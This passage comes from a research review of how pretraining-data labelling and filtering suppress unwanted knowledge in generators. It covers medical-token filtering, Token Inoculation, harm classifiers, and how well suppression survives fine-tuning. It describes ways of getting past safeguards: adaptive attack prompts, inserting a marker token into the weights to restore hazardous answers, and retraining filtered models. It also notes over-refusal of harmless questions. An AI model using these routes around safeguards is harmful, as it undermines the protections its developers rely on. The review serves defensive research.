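where h is the hidden state, f the long list, and ĥ the reconstruction of h. W, V, b and d are weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most of f at zero. Since only a few entries can be active for any token, each tends to respond to something recognisable. These entries are the features.

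The autoencoder had about 16,000 features, and Claude models helped pick out the 600 medical ones. One of these responded to references to health in general, and another to research on a single drug, Galafold.

A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were at least four standard deviations above their average activity. Requiring two features reduces false positives, because a general health feature may also respond to biochemistry, which the generator was meant to keep.

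The label then spreads outwards to neighbouring words. Suppose that in "insert the catheter", "catheter" strongly activates two medical features, while "the" and "insert" each weakly activate one. The program marks "catheter", then "the", then "insert", and stops at the first word with no medical activity. Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by looking at the results, and they acknowledge that the labels still contain systematic errors.

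Running Gemma over the whole training collection would have taken too much compute, so a more efficient labeller was trained to imitate these labels. It uses two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and a linear probe that combines their hidden states into a score for each token. The probe was trained on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical.

Small models trained for labelling were more accurate than a larger general model. A probe on the general model, ModernBERT-large (395 million parameters), had an F1 of 81.2%. A pair of models with 61 million parameters each reached 88.0%, and a larger version reached the final 89.4%. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, not with human judgement. But the more accurate labellers also filtered better. When every labeller removed exactly 20% of tokens, they produced better combinations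 of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere.

### Noisy and weak labels

To find out how much accuracy matters, Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels at random. If the labeller is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, the new error rate is

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The last term is there because flipping a wrong label corrects it. Their labeller had an accuracy of 0.89, so flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%.

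Filtering became much less effective when the labelling error rate rose slightly from its starting point, but further increases mattered less and less. A developer with a good labeller therefore has a strong reason to improve it further. However, the test used random errors, and real errors are likely to cluster. A labeller that misses one branch of medicine would leave that whole branch in the training text, even if its overall error rate was low.

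A poor labeller can still be useful with a low threshold. Suppose it marks 60% of medical tokens and 2% of other tokens at a high threshold, and 99% of medical tokens and 40% of other tokens at a low one. Lowering the threshold cuts the share of medical tokens left unmarked from 40% to 1%, while the share of other tokens left unmarked falls only from 98% to 60%. A large generator with plenty of data might still learn the other subjects from the unmarked tokens.

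Rathi and Radford saw this pattern when they trained generators of up to 521 million parameters at several thresholds. As the generators grew, stricter filtering brought them closer to the ideal of poor medical prediction and good prediction elsewhere. At a given size, however, stricter filtering made prediction worse on every subject, so the developer needs extra computation to make up for the labeller's imprecision.

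Token labellers can also learn from labels on whole sentences or documents. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 produce such labels, gave every token its text's label, and trained a token labeller on the result. This labeller agreed with the autoencoder's labels only slightly less often than one trained on them directly. The method probably works because "the" appears in medical and other documents alike, so its labels cancel out, while "catheter" appears almost entirely in medical ones. The resulting filters were slightly less effective, and they fell further behind as the generators grew.

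In another test, a weak labeller built on 13-million-parameter models labelled new examples, which were then used to train a labeller built on the 224-million-parameter version. The larger labeller became more accurate than the weak one when trained on token labels, but was always less accurate when trained on document labels. Rathi and Radford don't give a firm reason. One possibility is that a token labeller is trained on the same word in many different contexts, which helps average out mistakes, while a document labeller has far fewer examples.

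This matters most to developers of the largest models. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the generators they trained. A company training the most capable model in the world has no better model to take labels from, so it would have to use a weaker labeller or train a strong one on weak labels.

### Where to draw the line in a dual-use subject

A low threshold is less attractive when the developer wants to keep most of the subject. Token Inoculation, which puts a marker token before hazardous sentences and teaches the model to refuse when the token is absent, has this problem with biology. Lee and colleagues varied the hazard score above which a sentence gets the marker. A threshold of 0.25 marked 25% of the sentences in their collection of hazardous biology texts, and most of those sentences were about manipulating organisms. A threshold of −0.10 marked 86%,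 covering biology of all kinds.

The model answered more of the hazardous questions when too little text was marked, but marking too much lowered its accuracy on virology because it began refusing harmless questions too. On multiple-choice questions, the combined score for safety and usefulness was 0.70 with no marks in continued pretraining and peaked at 0.83 with a threshold of 0.15, which marked 40.5% of sentences.

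That threshold was also the lowest hazard score among the fine-tuning questions. When the model had to write out its answers, the best threshold fell to 0.05, and 99.9% of the fine-tuning questions for that test scored at least 0.05. So the marks seem to work best when they cover about the same range of material as the refusal training. The two ranges would still need to match even if the labeller were more accurate.

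The labels were fairly crude. In one passage about Epstein–Barr virus, the best multiple-choice threshold marked a sentence of ordinary immunology listing the immune cells that control the infection. Lee and colleagues also point out that the right boundary differs between services, and that moving it currently means marking the text again and retraining the model.

### How accurate current labellers are

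HarmFormer, a labeller for filtering web pages, gives a good idea of which content is hard to label. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (*Towards Safer Pretraining*, 2025) designed it to separate "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" pages, which only discuss it. A page about preventing suicide, for example, is topical. They trained the 149-million-parameter model on about 253,000 pages that GPT-4o had labelled using a detailed prompt.

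The table compares its accuracy on toxic pages with how common toxic and topical pages are in FineWeb, a large collection of web text.

| Kind of harm | Precision | Recall | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 59% | 44% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| Ideological harm, such as disinformation | 64% | 57% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Illegal activities | 77% | 75% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Sexual content | 92% | 88% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
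| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Any harm | 88% | 81% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

HarmFormer does worst on hate and violence, where pages that discuss the harm outnumber pages that promote it by about twelve to one. Most of the pages it wrongly marks only report something hateful or violent. On the open web, its precision could be lower than in the table, because the researchers removed many safe pages to balance the test data. If it found 44% of FineWeb's toxic pages on hate and violence and wrongly marked just 5% of the topical ones, its precision would be at most 43%.

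The overall F1 of 85% also measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o's own F1 was 83% on 491 pages labelled by human experts, and the researchers had used those pages to improve its prompt. HarmFormer's F1 fell to 73% on a separate collection of short texts from OpenAI. More than a third of the texts it marked as harmful there were not, although almost a third of the collection was harmful.

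Labellers that check requests and replies score much higher when the cases are clear. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including small labellers trained for safety and general language models told to act as labellers. The table shows some of the best results, and GPT-5.2's result on jailbreaks.

| Task | Labeller | Unwanted cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
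|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Harmful replies | Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Harmful replies | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Planted instructions | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |

The results for requests overstate accuracy because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases. The test also had only 300 harmless requests. A labeller that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests on average would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them, and that rate would still produce far more false alarms than hits where harmful requests are rare.

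Disguised requests are much harder to label correctly. Lakera Guard caught nearly all jailbreaks, but it also flagged most harmless requests written in the same style. Half of the specialised systems flagged at least 50% of these harmless requests, while the median for general language models was 14%. Waibl and colleagues conclude that specialised labellers often react to the disguise rather than to the request inside it. Almost all systems did poorly on words drawn as pictures out of keyboard characters, with a median detection rate of 11.6%.

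### Dialects and mentions of minority groups

An average error rate can hide errors that fall mainly on one group of people. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models still predicted harmless tweets well after detoxification. They compared tweets in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white speakers, with tweets that contained features of African-American English or words such as "gay" and "Muslim".

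With PPLM, which steers a generator by adjusting its hidden states, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on those mentioning minorities. This means the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell to just under half its earlier value on the white-aligned tweets and to less than a quarter on the others. Stronger detoxification also widened the gap between African-American English and white-aligned tweets. At the extreme, perplexity was about 400 times as high on the African-American English tweets.

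A likely cause is that words such as "gay" often appear in insults, so a labeller learns to flag the word itself. If the labeller also flags a dialect, a rewriting system might "correct" a user's ordinary speech. Loss masking would leave the generator able to read the dialect but less able to write it, and token removal would take away both abilities. Conditional training would teach the generator to write the dialect mainly under the "bad" marker.

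Current labellers may be fairer than those of 2021, but overall accuracy doesn't show this. If a dialect makes up 2% of harmless text and the labeller wrongly marks 20% of it as harmful, those errors add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate of false marks. HarmFormer's published scores are broken down by type of harm, not by dialect. HarmFormer also has trouble with pages that report hate, which suggests a related risk, because many of these pages are about the groups that suffer it. Mendu and colleagues studied only English and concede that their categories don't cover sensitivities specific to particular cultures.

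### Scoring a system with its own labeller

Unwanted content that a labeller consistently misses also distorts the results if researchers use the same labeller to evaluate the finished system. Suppose a generator produces 100 insults per million tokens, of which the labeller detects 90. Training on the filtered text reduces the detectable insults to 5 but leaves the other 10 unchanged. The measured drop is then 94%, from 90 to 5, while the real drop is 85%, from 100 to 15.

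Studies differ in how well they guard against this.

| Study | Source of the labels | Judge of the results | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues, toxicity | Detoxify | Detoxify | No |
| Park and colleagues | Their own labeller | The same labeller, an outside service and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partly |
| Rebuffel and colleagues | Their own labeller | The same labeller and human raters | Partly |
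| Rathi and Radford | A sparse autoencoder and Claude models | Loss on selected text, Claude Sonnet 4 and medical exams | Partly |
| Wang and colleagues, toxicity | A small toxicity classifier | An outside service, Perspective API | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Similarity to keyword lists | Public exam questions and other language models | Yes |

Korbak and colleagues reported a thirteenfold drop in toxicity from conditional training. The method may well have worked, but of these results, theirs is the most open to question because the size of the drop partly depends on what Detoxify can recognise.

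Rathi and Radford's text loss has a less obvious weakness. They used the autoencoder method to remove unrelated tokens from their test papers, so any medical language it failed to detect could be missing from both the filter and the test. Claude Sonnet 4 also helped produce the labels and later graded the generators' answers to health questions. That overlap is less serious, because judging whether an answer is correct is a different task from deciding whether a text is medical. The near-chance scores on two collections of medical exam questions are stronger evidence, because the questions came from outside sources and had fixed answers.

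Even a test built by someone else can favour a labeller if a related model wrote some of the test's examples. In an early run of BELLS-O, the small Mistral model Ministral 3B caught about 97% of harmful requests, far more than any other system. A modified Mistral model had written 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests. When Waibl and colleagues had an unrelated model paraphrase those 380, Ministral's overall score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. The drop is about 33 requests, or 9% of those paraphrased, and Ministral had apparently recognised these partly by their style.

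## Whether suppression survives further training and hostile users

Most of the results so far come from generators that researchers tested soon after training, without trying very hard to break them. Three things can undermine suppression once a generator is in real use. Companies fine-tune it for their own purposes, which can weaken its safeguards even if the new data are harmless. Some users write prompts meant to make it produce suppressed content. And anyone who has the weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole them, can retrain the generator, insert a marker token or delete the labeller.

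### Harmless fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues measured how harmless fine-tuning affects models with different pretraining. They first trained every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The models then looked about equally safe, rarely complying with harmful requests from four standard test sets. But after the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rate of harmful answers from the model with ordinary pretraining nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%.

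The table shows the rate after the mathematics training for models with different pretraining. From the third row on, each model adds one ingredient to the row above.

| Pretraining | Harmful answers after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful pages rewritten as educational material | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
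| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus tags on unsafe passages | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model comply with unsafe requests slightly more often. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the test counts only compliance, and a model trained on clean data may comply without knowing anything useful. Adding the rewritten pages then lowered the compliance rate by 10 percentage points, adding refusals lowered it by 8.5, and adding moral lessons lowered it by 5. Maini and colleagues call the moral lessons the largest gain, but in these figures their reduction is the smallest of the three.

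The tags cut the remaining rate by more than half. Some of that reduction may come from the tagged examples the model also saw while learning to follow instructions, rather than from tagging the pretraining text. It is also unclear whether the 8% figure relies on Safe Beam Search, which steers the model away from the tag as it writes.

When the researchers added tags only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, and they conclude that tagging has to start in pretraining. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because they describe the 30% model as given standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. Those three lowered the rate to 20% without any tags.

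Suppression by withholding the training signal also survived ordinary fine-tuning in the only test of it. After instruction training, the SLUNG models of Wang and colleagues still wrote less toxic text than a model that had learned to imitate the same posts. This test was gentler than the mathematics training because instruction examples mostly teach helpful, polite replies, which also discourages toxic text. The models had also seen little toxic text to begin with.

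### Users who try to draw out suppressed content

Maini and colleagues drew their test requests from fixed collections, whereas a determined user adapts to what works. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues simulated such a user by having another language model write prompts meant to provoke unwanted text, keep the most successful and write new ones modelled on them. After ten rounds, the generator with conditional training still produced much less toxic text and personal information than the ordinary one, by up to a factor of ten.

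Document filtering also held up well. Unlikelihood training, which penalises the generator for predicting unwanted tokens, was the most robust method for toxicity but the least robust for personal information. None of the methods stopped the attack, and the prompts became more effective each round, with no sign of levelling off. These generators were very small and could not follow instructions, so the test provides little evidence about the jailbreaks people use on current chatbots.

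A prompt can't extract knowledge that a generator never learned, but a user can supply that knowledge in the prompt. Rathi and Radford cite *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), in which document filtering failed to protect a model once it could retrieve the withheld information into its prompt. Safeguards added after pretraining did protect against this. A filtered model connected to a search engine could find the missing information without the user supplying it.

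Rathi and Radford add that larger models might need only a few such examples to pick up a dangerous skill. They argue that filtering would still help, because a model without the knowledge has to reason through the task at length, and a labeller run on that reasoning has more chances to detect the danger. They recommend combining filtering with other safeguards, including refusal training.

### Image models that combine harmless parts

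A user may also get unwanted content from a generator trained only on the harmless components of that content. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images. A labeller called LlavaGuard sorted about eight million images into safe and unsafe. Most or all of these images were made by other image generators. The unsafe category covers violence, nudity, hate, self-harm and five other kinds of content.

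Each finished generator had 1.2 billion parameters and produced 10,000 images. A tenth of the prompts were harmless, and the rest were meant to elicit unsafe content. The researchers then fine-tuned every generator on about 3,000 attractive images that LlavaGuard and three other labellers had all classified as safe.

| Training images labelled unsafe | Unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs after fine-tuning |
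|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Filtering the training data reduced unsafe output without lowering image quality on standard measures. But even with no images labelled unsafe in the training data, one in six outputs was unsafe. On the harmless prompts, about 1% of each generator's images were unsafe regardless of its training data, so filtering only made a difference when someone was trying to get unsafe content.

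The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in a collection of eight million images and 26.2% in a collection of one million. With a fixed amount of training, the generator also sees each image more often in the smaller collection. To check whether this explained the difference, Friedrich and colleagues trained another generator for twice as long on a collection in which 0.6% of images were unsafe. Its rate of unsafe outputs stayed between 18% and 19%.

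Some unsafe outputs remained after filtering, and LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe training images. The researchers therefore trained a new generator only on images that all four labellers considered safe, and the rate of unsafe outputs fell to 13.6%. Training on real photographs that LlavaGuard had passed gave a rate of 23.1%, so the problem isn't limited to artificial training images.

The text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers for the image generator, was another possible source. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe meanings, lowered the rate to 9.6%. But the rate didn't fall when the researchers kept the original encoder and removed the direction in its output that distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones.

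Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the image generator itself combines harmless parts into unsafe pictures. For example, a generator that has learned to draw knives, people and red paint from separate images may be able to draw a stabbing. Text generators can similarly combine "you" and "idiot" into an insult.

Nudity and sexual content became more common as the share of unsafe training images grew, while hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend. These results fit this account, since a generator needs training images of naked bodies to draw them well but can make a humiliating scene from ordinary people and objects alone.

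The evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers reached their explanation by ruling out others. They argue that missed images can't explain the remaining unsafe outputs, since a majority of the other three labellers flagged only 1.0% of the supposedly clean collection. But in their main experiment, a 1.2% share of unsafe images raised the rate of unsafe outputs by four percentage points, so missed images could account for the drop from 16.6% to 13.6%. Chance could also account for it, because repeated training runs on the clean collection averaged from 14.5% to 19.3%.

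Neither explanation accounts for the remaining 13.6%. Some of it may be false alarms, since the four labellers' estimates ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% for the generator with a 16.6% rate. Researchers could test the explanation directly by removing a harmless component, such as all pictures of knives, and checking whether the generator could still draw stabbings.

Fine-tuning on safe images raised the rate of unsafe output for every generator. Among those trained on about eight million images, the cleanest had the largest increase, 8.7 percentage points, and lost part of its advantage over the others. The rate for the generator with SafeCLIP rose by about as much in a shorter fine-tuning run, from 9.2% to 18.6%, but this generator remained safer than the one with the original encoder.

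This looks similar to the language models' change after the mathematics training, but the cause must be different, because the image generators had no refusal behaviour to lose. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that training on the attractive pictures made the generators more capable and their output more realistic. A clearly drawn weapon is more convincing to a viewer and easier for a labeller to recognise.

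### People who hold the weights

Lee and colleagues only claim that Token Inoculation offers protection when the provider runs the model on its own servers and controls the tokenizer. In this setting, outsiders can see the model's output and token scores but not its weights. Someone with the weights can put the marker token at the start of the model's answer, which a user of the service can't do.

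Doing so restored almost all of the hazardous knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, as it had in Qwen2.5-14B. Llama then answered 70.7% of the hazardous questions correctly, compared with 69.8% before Token Inoculation, and Phi-4 answered 72.9%, compared with 75.8% before.

The token still restored the model's hazardous knowledge after more refusal training. Lee and colleagues trained the Qwen model further to refuse jailbreak prompts, then asked it open-ended questions. It answered 1.3% of the hazardous questions correctly without the token and 43.6% with it, about the same as the original model. A model that had learned only to refuse, then received the same extra training, answered 0.5% with the token. This makes Token Inoculation useful to a provider that wants to give vetted researchers full access, but unsuitable on its own for a model with published weights.

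Leaving the token out of the published tokenizer would achieve little, because its embedding would still be in the weights. Deleting the embedding as well would remove the easiest way to get the hazardous answers, but the answers would remain in the rest of the network, and a short round of fine-tuning could probably recover them. Lee and colleagues say that an open release would need additional defences that act on the weights. They did not test whether harmless fine-tuning weakens the link between the token and the answers, a question that matters to any provider that lets customers fine-tune its models.

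Labellers outside the model offer even less protection once the weights are public. Friedrich and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can remove defences that operate while the model generates. Deleting a streaming labeller or switching off Safe Beam Search requires no training.

A generator that never learned the content is harder to exploit, since the attacker has to teach it. Rathi and Radford measured how much training this takes by fine-tuning their filtered generators on medical research articles until the generators predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one did. For each generator, they used the learning rate that reached this level in the fewest steps, which made the attack fairly strong. They ran the same attack on a generator that had learned medicine normally and then gone through RMU, a leading unlearning method. The table shows how much text the attack needed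 for the largest generators, which have 1.8 billion parameters.

| Defence | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Rathi and Radford summarise the result as a tenfold improvement, but only token removal comes close to that. The gap between masking and removal suggests that reading the medical words already teaches a generator part of what it needs to use them. Masking might leave SLUNG's models similarly easy to retrain, since they also read the content they are not supposed to write.

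Before the fine-tuning attack, the RMU generator had a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered generators, but its loss fell almost as soon as fine-tuning began. A model's performance on the suppressed subject is therefore a poor guide to how long the suppression will last. The 7,000-fold slowdown from token removal likewise measures how little medicine the generator learned, so it doesn't show how hard the generator would be to teach.

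The retraining attack also needed a smaller share of the original pretraining computation as the generators grew, against both filtering and RMU. RMU's protection weakened faster, so filtering's advantage increased with size, but retraining could still overcome filtering. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could add the withheld material back at reasonable cost to make a version for trusted users. They expect this to remain expensive for an attacker, but a well-funded one could do the same.

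O'Brien and colleagues had found a much larger benefit from document filtering than Rathi and Radford did. According to Rathi and Radford, O'Brien's team used a list of forbidden terms to filter dangerous material out of the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. This made the model ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than the best safeguards added after pretraining did, whereas Rathi and Radford's document filter was only 1.5 times more robust than RMU.

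The subject may explain much of this difference. Medical words are spread across most of Rathi and Radford's documents, while instructions for making weapons are presumably concentrated in far fewer documents, so a filter can discard those documents entirely. Such instructions are also harder for an attacker to find than medical articles, which anyone can download. But the two experiments also used different model sizes and safeguards, so the subject may not be the only reason.

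### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests marking, withholding and outside steering with the same model, data, labels and pressures. Rathi and Radford come closest. They compared masking, token removal and document filtering on generators of the same size, but didn't include marker tokens or an outside labeller. The measures also differ too much to combine. Maini and colleagues counted how often a model complied, Rathi and Radford measured how much text it took to retrain one, and Friedrich and colleagues counted unsafe pictures.

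A fair comparison would label one collection of text once and train several generators of the same size on it. One would train with marker tokens before the labelled passages, one with the loss on those passages masked, and one with the passages removed. An ordinary generator would work with an outside labeller trained on the same labels. Researchers would then fine-tune all the generators on the same harmless data, attack them with the same number of adaptive prompts, and retrain them on the same hazardous text. They would need to measure both how often each generator complied and whether its answers were correct, because a filtered generator may comply readily but give wrong answers.

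Anyone who holds the weights could insert the marker token or delete the outside labeller without any training, but they would have to teach the content to a generator trained with the passages removed. It is much harder to predict which design would best withstand harmless fine-tuning and persistent users, the pressures that matter most to a company that keeps its weights private.
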